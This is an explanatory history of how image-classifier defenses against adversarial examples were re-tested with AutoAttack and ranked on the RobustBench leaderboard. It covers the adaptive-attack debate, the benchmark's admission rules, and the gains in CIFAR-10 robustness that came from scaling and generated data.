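Every network faced the same four attacks with the same settings, under the type and size of limit its designers had chosen. The re-tested accuracy figures cover the full test set, or 1,000 images for ImageNet. Croce and Hein (2020) warn in the software's documentation, *AutoAttack*, that some of the published figures may come from part of the test set, or from a different network trained by the same method. Differences of a fraction of a point between the published and re-tested figures therefore mean little.

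### Modest overestimates and broken defenses

AutoAttack found lower robust accuracy than originally reported for every network except the one by Qin and colleagues. They had reported 52.81%, and AutoAttack measured 52.84%, a difference of three images in 10,000. But they had restarted a version of PGD 180 times with 200 iterations each, or up to 36,000 iterations per image, far more than AutoAttack uses.

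Of the other 48 networks, 35 lost less than 10 percentage points of accuracy, typically about 3. The remaining 13 lost more than 10 points, and 8 of those lost more than 30. Those 13 include two of the three retrained networks, and the designers' own versions of those two might have done better.

The table below lists six networks whose robustness was overestimated for different reasons, or against which different attacks failed. The network from Mądry and colleagues is the standard adversarially trained one. The others come from papers by Wang and Zhang, Mustafa and colleagues, Pang and colleagues, Chan and colleagues, and Atzmon and colleagues. All figures are percentages, and the last five columns give accuracy under each of the four attacks and under all four together.

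| Network | Clean | Published | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | FAB, targeted | Square | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry, CIFAR-10 | 87.14 | 47.04 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 |
| Wang and Zhang, CIFAR-10 | 92.82 | 66.9 | 69.62 | 29.73 | 29.10 | 66.77 | 26.93 |
| Mustafa, CIFAR-10 | 89.16 | 32.32 | 8.16 | 1.13 | 0.71 | 33.91 | 0.28 |
| Pang, CIFAR-10 | 93.52 | 31.4 | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 |
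| Chan, CIFAR-10 | 93.79 | 15.5 | 2.06 | 0.53 | 58.13 | 71.43 | 0.26 |
| Atzmon, MNIST | 99.35 | 97.35 | 99.10 | 94.16 | 95.26 | 90.86 | 90.85 |

The published robust accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' network is a typical example of a modest overestimate. The original test missed a few adversarial examples but was roughly right. The three gradient-based attacks use different losses and search methods, yet the robust accuracies they measured were within half a percentage point of one another. Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, found fewer adversarial examples, as one would expect on a network whose gradients are sound.

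The published test of Mustafa and colleagues' network was far too weak. Croce and Hein also ran six ordinary versions of PGD on the network, each with 100 iterations and five restarts. All six reduced its accuracy to about 17% or lower, compared with the published 32%, so existing attacks were enough to show that the claim was wrong.

Wang and Zhang's network is one of five, from four papers, that used variations on adversarial training. On each, Auto-PGD with cross-entropy left accuracy within four points of the published figure. All four attacks together reduced accuracy to between 27% and 37%, which is 23 to 40 points below the published figures. These networks had some robustness, but less than Mądry and colleagues' older network.

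AutoAttack reduced six networks' accuracy under attack to about 1% or less, from published figures between 15.5% and 64.25%. One of the six was Pang and colleagues' network in the table. They had replaced the usual training loss with one that pulls each image's internal representation toward a fixed point for its class. A second version, which added adversarial training, scored 43.48%, down from a published 55%. Its remaining robustness probably came from the adversarial training, since the network trained with the new loss alone had almost none.

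The corrections changed the ranking of defenses as well as their scores. Croce and Hein tested 25 CIFAR-10 networks at the usual limit of 8/255. Of the five with the highest published robust accuracy, only Carmon and colleagues' network stayed in the top five, moving from third to first. The other four dropped to 16th or lower. Seven of the 25 had higher published robust accuracy than Mądry and colleagues' network but lower accuracy when re-tested. The best published result was 68.7%, up from 47.0% for Mądry and colleagues' network. In the re-test, the best result was 59.5%, up from 44.0%.

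### What each attack contributed

Targeted Auto-PGD alone reduced accuracy below what the designers had reported on 45 of the 49 networks. FAB did so on 39, Auto-PGD with cross-entropy on 21 and Square Attack on 17. On most adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, targeted Auto-PGD was nearly as effective alone as all four attacks combined. On Carmon and colleagues' network, for example, the other three together caused the network to misclassify just one more image out of 10,000.

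The case for using four attacks rests on the networks where at least one of them failed badly. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy left Pang and colleagues' network with 89.48% accuracy, while targeted Auto-PGD and FAB each reduced its accuracy to zero. On Chan and colleagues' network, Auto-PGD with cross-entropy worked well, but FAB and Square Attack, which are meant to be safeguards, left accuracy at 58% and 71%.

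Croce and Hein put Square Attack's worst failure at 70 points, but their appendix contains a larger one. On an ensemble of networks from an earlier paper by Pang and colleagues, Square Attack left accuracy at 88.55%, while targeted Auto-PGD cut it to 0.01%. FAB and targeted Auto-PGD both fell furthest behind the best attack on a network whose output jumps abruptly. Square Attack did best there, and FAB found no adversarial examples. Square Attack was also strongest, or tied for strongest, on all nine MNIST networks.

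Attacks that are about equally strong may also break different images. FAB alone reduced the accuracy of Wang and Zhang's network to 29.10%, and all four attacks together reduced it to 26.93%, so the other three broke 217 images that FAB had missed.

### Randomized defenses

Croce and Hein also report nine results for networks with random components. A single success against such a network may be luck, so they classified each altered image five times and averaged the results. All nine figures were lower than published, seven by more than 10 points and three by more than 25.

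The nine results are weaker evidence than they may appear, because they come from only three papers, and six of them are for three versions of one model, JEM, at two limits. The JEM paper showed its robust accuracy only in plots, so Croce and Hein had to extrapolate the "published" figures from its tables. Random components also had little influence on JEM. Croce and Hein attacked the simplest version as if it had no random components, then reused the same altered images on the other two.

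### Which ideas survived

The best CIFAR-10 networks all used some form of adversarial training. The top three also used extra data. Carmon and colleagues (59.53% accuracy under attack) and Alayrac and colleagues (56.03%) added unlabeled images, and Hendrycks and colleagues (54.92%) first trained their network on another dataset. The best network without extra data, by Rice and colleagues, reached 53.42%. Larger networks were not reliably more robust than smaller ones.

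On MNIST, the most robust network was one that Zhang and colleagues had trained so that they could prove its robustness. They certified it as robust on 93.32% of the test images, and it still classified 93.96% correctly under AutoAttack. These figures are lower and upper bounds on the network's robust accuracy, and they differ by only 0.64 percentage points.

### Thirteen tailored attacks

Florian Tramèr, Nicholas Carlini, Wieland Brendel and Aleksander Mądry published *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* in February 2020, a month before AutoAttack's first release. Brendel worked at Tübingen, like Croce and Hein. They picked thirteen defenses from three leading conferences, each to illustrate a different idea. To design an attack for each defense, they read its paper and code, guessed why the original test might have failed, tried the simplest attack that would exploit that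 weakness, and revised it if necessary. All thirteen defenses lost much of their claimed robustness, and the researchers behind twelve of them confirmed the results.

One of the thirteen defenses, by Roth and colleagues, was a detector that added random noise to an image and rejected the image if the network's scores shifted too much. Roth and colleagues had claimed a detection rate of 71.4%. The detector could catch standard attacks because PGD produces abnormally high confidence in the wrong answer, while attacks that look for the smallest change stop next to the decision boundary, where noise can easily flip the answer. Tramèr and colleagues took an ordinary photograph from another class and altered the attacked image until the network's scores matched that photograph's. The detector caught 17% of these images, or 10% with a stronger version of the attack. When the team also averaged over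 the noise during the attack, the detector caught none.

A defense by Yin and colleagues was harder to fault, and Tramèr's team at first expected it to hold. It had one adversarially trained detector per class, and rejected an image if the detector for the predicted class gave a low score. The designers had built their own tailored attack, which first fooled the classifier and then raised the highest score among the wrong classes' detectors. But only the predicted class's detector affects whether an image is rejected, so if the classifier predicts "dog," raising the cat detector's score doesn't help the attack. Tramèr's team called this attack's loss function inconsistent, because it can rise without bringing the attack closer to success. They instead chose one wrong class at the start and optimized the image to make the classifier predict that class and its detector give a high score. With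 the detectors set to reject 5% of normal images, robust accuracy fell from 30% to 11%.

Other defenses fell to simpler attacks. Pang and colleagues had reported 48.4% accuracy for their ensemble at a small perturbation limit of 0.01, using 10 iterations of PGD. Tripling the step size reduced accuracy to 26%, and increasing the iterations to 250 reduced it to 10%. Repeating the attack three times reduced it to 7%, and a different kind of attack, also repeated, reduced it to zero. Another ensemble, by Sen and colleagues, fell to 1.5% when the re-testing team averaged the predictions of its three networks and ran ordinary PGD on the average.

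### How many needed a tailored attack?

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr and colleagues concluded that "adaptive attacks cannot be automated." One NeurIPS reviewer pointed out that the team had broken many of the thirteen defenses by adjusting PGD's settings, which AutoAttack does automatically, and asked how many really needed a tailored attack. The meta-review also records early concerns about how the team had chosen the defenses, although the reviewers eventually agreed to accept the paper.

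The descriptions of the defenses allow a rough answer. AutoAttack cannot be run without modification on six of the thirteen. Five of these could reject suspicious inputs, and one of those five was for speech recognition. The sixth assumed a limit on the number of pixels an attacker could change, a kind of limit AutoAttack does not cover. The other seven were classifiers of the kind it can attack, though some were randomized. Croce and Hein had tested four of these seven.

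| Defense | Accuracy after AutoAttack | Accuracy after the tailored attack |
|---|---|---|
| Pang and colleagues' training loss | 0% | under 0.5% |
| Pang and colleagues' ensemble | 0% (limit 0.02) | 0% (limit 0.01) |
| ME-Net, ordinary training | 18.2% | 15% |
| ME-Net, adversarial training | 26.3% | 32% |
| k-winners-take-all | 18.5% | 0.16% (a different network) |

AutoAttack and the attack by Tramèr and colleagues both defeated Pang and colleagues' training loss, but in different ways. Tramèr's team found that the network's largest logit was near 0 and the rest were near −200, a gap wide enough to make the gradient of cross-entropy vanish. Dividing the logits by a large constant helped only a little. The team then noticed that the network picks the class whose fixed point is nearest to the image's representation, so they pulled the representation directly toward each wrong class's point.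 AutoAttack did not require this analysis because its DLR loss does not depend on the scale of the logits.

Tramèr and colleagues write that, of the four defenses both teams tested, AutoAttack only partly succeeded on two that they had broken completely, but they don't name the two. The description fits k-winners-take-all, the network whose output jumps abruptly. It fits ME-Net, which discards random pixels and reconstructs the image, less well, because neither team broke that defense completely. Tramèr and colleagues' tailored attack was 3 points stronger than AutoAttack on the ordinary version of ME-Net but about 6 points weaker on the adversarially trained one. The adversarially trained version was also less robust than the same kind of network with adversarial training alone, which keeps over 40% accuracy under attack.

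### The argument over a fixed test

Tramèr and colleagues' objection to fixed tests applies beyond these four cases. For any given attack, they argue, someone can build a defense that stops it without being robust. For example, rounding an undefended network's final scores very finely would mask its gradients. An ensemble that includes a gradient-free attack would catch that trick, but a designer who knows all four attacks can look for another trick or find one by accident. Tramèr and colleagues therefore wanted papers to focus on tailored attacks and move the rest to an appendix.

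The problem with this advice is that designers usually test their own new defenses. Nearly all of the thirteen papers that Tramèr and colleagues examined had included an adaptive attack, yet all thirteen had overestimated their defenses. Another NeurIPS reviewer noted that designers might neglect strong adaptive attacks, intentionally or not. A fixed test prevents designers from choosing the attacks and keeps the scores comparable.

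AutoAttack also saves experts' time. *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks* (2020) documents, keystroke by keystroke, how another defense was broken. The work took two and a half hours from the first look at the code, which the paper describes as typical. That is not long for one defense, but at the same rate, the 35 papers in Croce and Hein's study would have taken an expert nearly ninety hours. AutoAttack needed no expert, only about as much computing time as the defenses' designers had used for their own tests.

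Yao, Bielik and colleagues (2021) weakened the claim that nobody could automate adaptive attacks. In *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*, they used a program to search for the best combination of reusable attack parts for each defense. The program found between 3.0% and 50.8% more adversarial examples than AutoAttack on 10 of 24 defenses, and did about as well or slightly better on the other 14.

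*AutoAdvExBench* (2025) had language models do the whole job, working from the defenses' code in four steps modeled on a human attacker's. The strongest agent broke 18 of 24 defenses written as exercises, but only 9 of 51 in researchers' original code. In the paper's conference version, an ensemble of agents broke 87% of the exercises and 37% of the researchers' defenses. Both projects automated the tailoring of attacks to defenses, which is evidence against Tramèr and colleagues' claim that only people can do it. The results also support their other claim, that one fixed list of attacks is not enough.

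Croce and Hein had proposed AutoAttack only as a minimal test, and Tramèr and colleagues accepted non-adaptive attacks as a useful sanity check. The two sides disagreed mostly about which result a paper should put first. Readers can use both teams' results, since the lowest accuracy under any valid attack is the best estimate of a defense's robustness. For ME-Net, that means taking one figure from each team. Croce and colleagues built RobustBench on this principle, with AutoAttack as the standard test and an open invitation to submit tailored attacks.

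## How RobustBench was built and what it admits, 2020–2021

RobustBench grew out of a results table in the documentation of AutoAttack's code. The table listed the defenses that Croce and Hein had tested, each with its clean accuracy, published robust accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack. They planned to add new defenses as they appeared and invited readers to suggest some. The table for CIFAR-10 under the ℓ∞ limit eventually grew to 44 networks, and shorter tables covered CIFAR-100, MNIST and the ℓ2 limit.

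In October 2020, Croce, Hein and colleagues at other universities launched the RobustBench leaderboard as a separate website, with AutoAttack as its standard test. They also kept the older CIFAR tables up to date until September 2021, when Croce and Hein stopped updating them and referred readers to RobustBench.

Earlier comparisons of defenses besides Robust ML and DEEPSEC also had weaknesses. The NeurIPS conference hosted contests for robust models in 2017 and 2018, but each had a deadline, so, as Croce and colleagues point out, the results could show only the best defenses of that moment. Another leaderboard stayed open but relied on a single black-box attack, RayS, which uses only the network's final answer. Its robust accuracies tended to be too high, even compared with the figures the defenses' designers had published.

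### Authors and funding

RobustBench's 2021 paper has eight authors. Croce and Hein were at Tübingen, and Maksym Andriushchenko, Edoardo Debenedetti and Nicolas Flammarion at EPFL. Vikash Sehwag and Prateek Mittal were at Princeton, and Mung Chiang at Purdue. Debenedetti joined after the first version, and the 2021 paper lists him, Croce, Andriushchenko and Sehwag as equal contributors.

The groups' earlier work gives some idea of what each contributed. Croce and Hein had developed AutoAttack in Tübingen, and Andriushchenko and colleagues had developed Square Attack at EPFL and Tübingen. The benchmark's privacy analysis follows a method that Mittal had published with Liwei Song, so the Princeton group probably led that part.

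The German Federal Ministry of Education and Research funded Croce and Hein through the Tübingen AI Center, and the German Research Foundation (DFG) funded them through a cluster of excellence in machine learning and a further grant. The benchmark cost very little to run. GitHub, a site for sharing code, hosts the website and software for free. In 2021 the trained models took up about 24 gigabytes, which fitted into a storage plan costing two dollars a month. The tests ran on graphics processors that the research groups already had.

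### Three versions of the paper

Croce and colleagues described RobustBench in an October 2020 preprint, in a shorter paper and a talk at an ICLR 2021 workshop, and in a full paper for NeurIPS 2021. The benchmark grew quickly between versions.

| | Preprint, 2020 | ICLR workshop, 2021 | NeurIPS, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datasets | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet |
| Types of change | ℓ∞, ℓ2 | ℓ∞, ℓ2, common corruptions | ℓ∞, ℓ2, common corruptions |
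| Robust models to download | 19 | 30 | over 80 |

Common corruptions are changes such as fog, blur and noise, which can degrade an image without any attacker. RobustBench measures robustness to them without an attack algorithm, by averaging a model's accuracy over different types and severities of corruption.

Croce and colleagues also changed how they treated adaptive attacks. In the workshop paper, they accepted results from such attacks but expected them to complement AutoAttack only "in some exceptional cases." By the NeurIPS paper, they were encouraging people to submit adaptive attacks, had added an automatic warning for models on which AutoAttack might be unreliable, and had committed to running further attacks on the flagged models themselves.

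Croce and colleagues also became more careful about the defenses that RobustBench excludes. In the workshop paper, they stated that they knew of no competitive defense based solely on any of the excluded techniques. In the NeurIPS paper, they made that claim only for defenses that rely on zero gradients. They still put standard attacks before tailored ones, whereas Tramèr and colleagues wanted tailored attacks to come first, with standard ones in an appendix. In the software's documentation, Croce and colleagues argue that one can mostly estimate robustness accurately without tailored attacks, as long as one restricts the kinds of model tested.

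### The three admission rules

RobustBench requires a classifier to have gradients with respect to the image that are generally nonzero, to always give the same output for the same image, and to classify without solving an optimization problem each time. Croce and colleagues wrote these rules to keep out defenses that stopped standard attacks without making the model robust, after seeing the same few features recur in such defenses.

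The rule on gradients excludes models that round their input coarsely, such as those using thermometer encoding. Three of AutoAttack's four attacks follow gradients and would make no progress on such a model. The fourth, Square Attack, doesn't use gradients, and attacks of that kind are generally weaker. Athalye and colleagues had broken thermometer encoding by replacing its rounding step with a smooth approximation, but an attacker has to find a suitable replacement for each new defense, which a fixed test can't do.

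Randomness makes gradients noisy, and although averaging over many random draws often helps, Tramèr and colleagues had shown that it may not be enough. Randomness also makes robust accuracy ambiguous. Suppose a randomized network labels an altered image correctly 90% of the time. The image will probably count as robust in a single trial, but an attacker who can submit it ten times has a 65% chance of getting at least one wrong answer (1 − 0.9¹⁰), so the score depends on how many tries the test allows. The rule against randomness keeps out ME-Net, which discards pixels at random.

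Defense-GAN, which Athalye and colleagues partially broke in 2018, is an example of a model that optimizes while it classifies. It searches the pictures that an image-generating network can produce for the one closest to the input, then classifies that picture instead. To compute a gradient, an attacker would have to work backward through every step of the search, which is very difficult or takes an enormous amount of computation. Attackers usually design a combination of losses by hand instead.

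Tom Brown and colleagues had discussed some of these restrictions in 2018 for the warm-up round of a contest on adversarial examples, and described a trivial defense that withstands gradient-based attacks and some black-box ones.

RobustBench allows models with mathematical proofs of robustness and lists some, but its rules exclude randomized models, even those whose guarantees are sound. This rules out a well-known method of obtaining proofs, published by Jeremy Cohen and colleagues in 2019, which adds random noise to many copies of an image and takes a vote among the model's answers. In its documentation, RobustBench writes that defenses that break its rules seldom improve robustness, but it exempts defenses with provable guarantees from this criticism.

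Croce and colleagues conceded that their restrictions may bias the leaderboard and discourage research on the defenses they exclude. They considered reliable scores more important than accepting every defense, because an unrestricted leaderboard might list defenses whose robustness is drastically overestimated. They promised to lift a restriction once someone develops a reliable standard test for the models it excludes.

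In practice, the rules favor adversarial training. It changes how a network learns, but the resulting network is ordinary and deterministic, so it meets all three conditions. Its success on the leaderboard is therefore good evidence that it beats other methods of training ordinary networks, but weaker evidence against defenses that work by randomizing or processing the input.

### From submission to leaderboard

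A team that wants to list a new defense fills in a form on GitHub. RobustBench's software can run AutoAttack on the team's network and write the results to a file. The team adds the remaining details by hand, including the paper, the type of network, any extra training data and the robust accuracy the paper reported. Croce and colleagues' example file, for a network by Leslie Rice, Eric Wong and Zico Kolter, lists a clean accuracy of 85.34%, a reported robust accuracy of 58% and an accuracy under AutoAttack of 53.42%.

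The defense must meet the three rules and be described in a paper, which can be a preprint. The team must also supply the network's checkpoint, a file containing its trained parameters. RobustBench's maintainers then run AutoAttack themselves, so the score does not depend on the team's own test. Teams that don't want to publish their checkpoint can email it privately, and the maintainers will list the network without offering it for download.

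In the workshop paper, Croce and colleagues also allowed temporary entries without a checkpoint. The model's designers had to run AutoAttack themselves, and the leaderboard marked the result as unverified. The maintainers reserved the right to remove the entry if the designers never supplied the checkpoint.

AutoAttack has random elements, such as Square Attack's choice of squares, so the team checked whether repeated runs gave nearly the same result. They ran it with four random seeds on each of four networks, and the standard deviation was at most 0.018 percentage points, or about two images in 10,000. Average run times for the four networks ranged from 1.6 to 15.1 hours on one graphics processor, and less robust networks generally took less time.

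For ImageNet, RobustBench uses a fixed random sample of 5,000 images, because the usual test set of 50,000 is too large for attacks that need a lot of computation. ImageNet networks also resize and crop pictures in different ways, so attackers do not face exactly the same problem on each one. The maintainers accept these differences as part of a network's design and apply the same ℓ∞ limit of 4/255 to all. They also specify which versions of the underlying software to use, after finding that changing versions could shift clean accuracy by up to 0.16 points.

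The leaderboard shows each network's clean accuracy and its accuracy under AutoAttack. A separate column gives the best known robust accuracy, which is the lowest figure from AutoAttack or any other valid attack. Anyone who finds a stronger attack on a listed network can submit the result. The leaderboard marks entries that used extra training data, because such data gives a clear advantage in both clean and robust accuracy.

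The extra column usually makes little difference. Sven Gowal and colleagues tested their networks with AutoAttack combined with another attack, MultiTargeted. On their most robust CIFAR-10 network, they measured 65.87% robust accuracy, while Croce and Hein measured 65.88% with AutoAttack alone, a difference of one image in 10,000. On a smaller network, the figures were 62.76% and 62.80%.

Croce and colleagues promised to replace AutoAttack as the standard attack if a new one consistently did better on a wide range of models, used a similar amount of computation and needed no adjustment for each model. An attack that works on only one network can still correct that network's score in the best-known column.

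### The k-winners-take-all case

The k-winners-take-all network, published by Chang Xiao, Peilin Zhong and Changxi Zheng at ICLR 2020, showed why the leaderboard needed that column. It keeps only the k largest values in a layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can change which values are kept, which makes the output jump. The network has non-zero gradients, so it satisfies RobustBench's rules, but the gradient at one image is a poor guide to the network's output on nearby images.

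Xiao and colleagues had reported 52.4% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, but AutoAttack reduced it to 18.50%. Square Attack accounted for more than 10 points of the drop, after the three gradient-based attacks had finished. Carlini and colleagues' guidelines list this kind of result as a warning sign, and it suggested that the gradient-based attacks had failed.

Croce and colleagues then tried a very simple adaptive attack. They ran Square Attack with 30 random restarts instead of one, and accuracy fell to 7.40%. Restarts help because the attack chooses its squares at random, so a new run may succeed on an image where an earlier one failed. But at AutoAttack's usual 5,000 queries per run, thirty runs can take 150,000 queries for a single image.

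AutoAttack had thus removed about 34 of the 45 points by which the original figure was too high. It had shown that the defense was much weaker than its designers believed and weaker than ordinary adversarial training. But its figure of 18.50% was two and a half times the 7.40% found after restarts. Even 7.40% is only an upper bound, and Tramèr and colleagues' tailored attack had reduced the accuracy of another network of the same type to 0.16%.

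In September 2021, the developers added an automatic check for this warning sign to AutoAttack. The software now warns the user if Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points beyond what the gradient-based attacks achieved, which is more than 20 images on the full CIFAR-10 test set. Networks with sound gradients can stay well below this threshold. On Carmon and colleagues' network, for example, Square Attack could have fooled the network on at most one image that the gradient-based attacks had missed.

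The warning is a reason to examine a defense further, but it does not correct the score. It appears only when Square Attack succeeds where the gradient-based attacks fail, so a defense that withstands all four attacks does not trigger it.

### The model collection

RobustBench's collection of trained networks, the Model Zoo, made it much easier to study many defenses at once. Before, a researcher who wanted to compare ten networks had to find ten sets of code and deal with small differences in how each network was built and scaled its input. Now the researcher can download a network and load it in a common format with two lines of code. Each network's designers must give permission to include it and can choose the license, though most use a permissive one.

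One purpose of RobustBench was to provide a better testing ground for new attacks. Researchers had usually tried these on just two well-known defenses, one by Mądry and colleagues and one by Hongyang Zhang and colleagues. Croce and colleagues noted that by the time of the workshop paper, the two best attacks on Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network differed by only 0.03 percentage points, or three images in 10,000. Differences that small may show only how well an attack suits that network.

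A tutorial by Croce and colleagues demonstrates the procedure on Carmon and colleagues' network, using 50 images. The network labels 92% of them correctly before any attack, 58% under ordinary PGD, and 52% under a reduced version of AutoAttack with two of its attacks. Under the full AutoAttack, it labels 59.53% of all 10,000 test images correctly. The weaker attacks give lower figures only because the 50 images are a small and, by chance, difficult sample, so scores from a quick test don't belong on the leaderboard.

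The team also used the collection to check how robustness relates to other properties. These comparisons cover far more defenses than most earlier studies, and some patterns are clear. However, the comparisons are not controlled, because the networks differ in size, training data and many other respects.

Robust networks tend to be underconfident: they are right more often than their probabilities imply. A well-calibrated network would be right on about 80% of the images to which it assigns a probability of 80%. The team sorted predictions into 15 bands by confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy. They then looked for the best temperature, a number that divides all the logits before they are converted into probabilities. For most robust networks it was below 1, which makes the probabilities more extreme. For example, with logits of 5, 3 and 1, a temperature of 0.5 raises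 the top probability from 87% to 98% without changing the answer.

This correction did not solve the problem entirely, since most networks trained against ℓ2 changes were worse calibrated than an ordinary network both before and after it. The two exceptions were a network by Logan Engstrom and colleagues, which had an average gap of 1.41% before the correction, compared with 3.71% for the ordinary network, and one by Gowal and colleagues, which had a gap of 1.00% after it, compared with 1.11%. Anyone using a robust network's probabilities to decide when to trust it would therefore need to check them first.

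Robustness to attacks did not always carry over to natural changes. In the tutorial, an ordinary network correctly labeled 74.4% of 1,000 heavily fogged CIFAR-10 pictures, but three adversarially trained networks scored only between 22.0% and 38.8%. Adversarial training did help on average across all types of corruption, so a robust network's accuracy on one type can be a poor guide to its accuracy on corrupted pictures in general.

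The team also tested how much the networks leak about their training data. In a membership inference attack, someone tries to work out from a network's confidence whether a particular image was in its training set. Croce and colleagues found that some robust networks leaked more than ordinary ones but others did not, so robustness doesn't necessarily increase leakage. Overfitting was a major cause. Networks that did much better on their training images than on new ones leaked more, whether or not they were robust.

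## Adoption of the leaderboard and what its scores record, 2021–2026

By 2026, researchers routinely used AutoAttack to measure the robustness of image classifiers, including many that never appeared on RobustBench. The leaderboard's newest models dated from 2024. Its top score had risen considerably by then, mostly because researchers trained larger networks on far more images.

### Use by other researchers

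In *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021), Lorenz and colleagues questioned the benchmark but described it as widely recognized. In *VanillaBench* (2026), Bunzel called it the most widely used standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness.

Researchers who are not competing for a place on the leaderboard also use AutoAttack. Yu, Su and Zhu (2026), of Tsinghua University in Beijing, call it the "community-standard ensemble attack" in *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*. They studied activation functions, the simple curves that a network applies to the values inside it. In their main experiment, they tried 50 settings of each of three families of curve and measured robust accuracy with AutoAttack. Networks were most robust when the maximum of the curve's second derivative, which measures how sharply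 the curve bends, was between 4 and 10. Using the same test let them compare all 150 networks directly, but the results are somewhat noisy because they trained each network only once.

Researchers also use AutoAttack on randomized models, which RobustBench doesn't admit. In *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026) tested a network built from simulated oscillators, which starts from random internal values each time it classifies an image. It reached 76.63% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack's randomized version. This is higher than any score on the leaderboard, but the team does not present it as a record. The randomized version is a different test, which omits FAB and Square Attack, so they ran Square Attack separately and cited RobustBench scores only for context.

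The network in first place on the leaderboard comes from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US government research center. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained it with funding from the US Department of Energy and describe their method in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. By August 2025, 735 people had bookmarked Croce and colleagues' software on GitHub and 100 had made their own copies. These numbers are a weak sign of use, since bookmarking takes almost no effort.

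### The CIFAR-10 record

The most commonly reported RobustBench score is for CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255. Carmon and colleagues' network, which led Croce and Hein's 2020 re-test, had a robust accuracy of 59.53%, and by 2024 the best was 73.71%. The table below lists the main steps, using the best known robust accuracy from RobustBench as of April 2026. The networks after Carmon's come from Gowal, Rebuffi, Wang, Peng, Bartoldson and their colleagues. In the names of WideResNet image networks, the first number is the depth in layers and the second is the width multiplier.

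| Network | Paper dated | Architecture | Images added to CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carmon | 2019 | WideResNet-28-10 | Outside images | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| Gowal | October 2020 | WideResNet-70-16 | Outside images | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| Rebuffi | March 2021 | WideResNet-70-16 | Outside images | 92.23% | 66.56% |
| Wang | 2023 | WideResNet-70-16 | 50 million generated | 93.25% | 70.69% |
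| Peng | 2023 | Modified WideResNet-70-16 | 50 million generated | 93.27% | 71.07% |
| Bartoldson | 2024 | WideResNet-94-16 | 300 million generated | 93.68% | 73.71% |

Clean accuracy rose at every step too, so these gains did not come from giving up accuracy on ordinary pictures.

Many teams submitted several versions of their method, so the causes of higher scores can be roughly separated. Gowal and colleagues also trained a WideResNet-28-10, the same architecture as Carmon's, which reached 62.76%. Their training method therefore added about 3 points, and the larger network added another 3. Without outside images, the larger network reached only 57.14%, so the images added almost 9 points, more than the other two changes combined.

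Rebuffi and colleagues raised the record by 0.69 points by improving data augmentation, the practice of training on altered copies of the images. Their gain without outside images was larger. They added a million images made by a diffusion model, a program that learns to turn random noise into realistic images step by step. Their WideResNet-70-16 reached 64.20%, about 7 points more than Gowal's had without outside images. RobustBench does not count generated images as extra data.

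Later in 2021, Gowal and colleagues published networks trained with 100 million generated images. At each of three sizes, these networks were 1.8 to 2.7 points more robust than Rebuffi's, which had used one million. The smallest, with 18 layers, scored 58.50%, slightly better than the 70-layer network Gowal's team had trained without added images.

Better generators then mattered more than additional images. Wang and colleagues used the same architecture as Gowal and half as many generated images, but a newer diffusion model raised robust accuracy from 66.10% to 70.69%. Even their smaller WideResNet-28-10, with 20 million generated images, reached 67.31%, more than any earlier network. Peng and colleagues changed the architecture and gained only 0.38 points. Bartoldson and colleagues returned to an ordinary WideResNet and gained 2.64 points by using a larger network and more images.

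In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues (2025) reported the highest published AutoAttack result for a network trained this way, with 74.97% robust accuracy and 95.76% clean accuracy. It isn't the leaderboard's top score as of April 2026. They used a vision transformer, a network that cuts an image into patches and learns which patches to compare. Earlier transformers had done poorly on CIFAR-10, and the most robust one on the leaderboard scores 57.58%.

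According to Wu and colleagues, earlier transformers had overfitted because they had too little data. The team trained one of their networks on different mixtures of real and generated images and tested it with 40 steps of PGD, which is quicker than AutoAttack but gives slightly higher figures. The network's accuracy under this attack rose from 56.9% with CIFAR-10 images alone to 73.8% with nine generated images for every real one. They also had to replace the usual training algorithm because the transformer reached only 75% clean accuracy with it. A larger network and longer training gave the rest of the gain. Under AutoAttack, their smaller transformer scored 71.31% after 2,000 passes through the data, and the larger one scored 74.97% after 10,000.

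### Scaling laws

Bartoldson and colleagues wanted to know whether CIFAR-10 remained unsolved only because nobody had trained on a large enough scale. They trained eight sizes of WideResNet, with 6 million to 316 million parameters, on 5 million to 100 million generated images. The images came from seven generators with Fréchet inception distances (FID) ranging from 35.54 to 1.65. FID measures image quality by comparing the statistics of generated and real pictures, and a perfect match scores zero.

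They then looked for a formula that would predict the loss from the size of the network and the number and quality of the images. One of the three approaches they tried can be written as

L = A / N^α + B(1 + FID)^ζ / D^β + E(1 + FID)^ε

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants fitted to the results. The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second as the dataset grows. The third depends only on image quality, so it sets a floor that scaling cannot lower.

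The fitted floor was 0.56 for one of the better generators, with an FID of 1.76, and 0.48 for perfect generated images. Another formula, which allowed a more complicated effect of image quality, gave 0.55 and 0.52. Both formulas include a floor, but better images would lower it less under the second.

The formula also indicates how to divide a fixed amount of computing between a larger network and more images. With good generated images, the network and the dataset should grow at about the same rate. For ten times the computing, the network should be about 3.0 times as large and the dataset about 3.3 times as large. With the worst generator, more of the increase should go into the network, because additional images help less.

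By this measure, Wang and colleagues' record network was too large for the data it was trained on. Bartoldson and colleagues tested the prediction with a deeper but narrower network, with 79 million parameters instead of 267 million. Within the same training budget, it reached 71.59%, compared with 70.69% for Wang's. The smaller network also takes less compute to run after training.

The team used more computation for its record network, training it on 500 million images, counting repeats, which took over 10²¹ arithmetic operations. With the usual ten attack steps, a round of adversarial training takes about nine times as much computation as a round of ordinary training.

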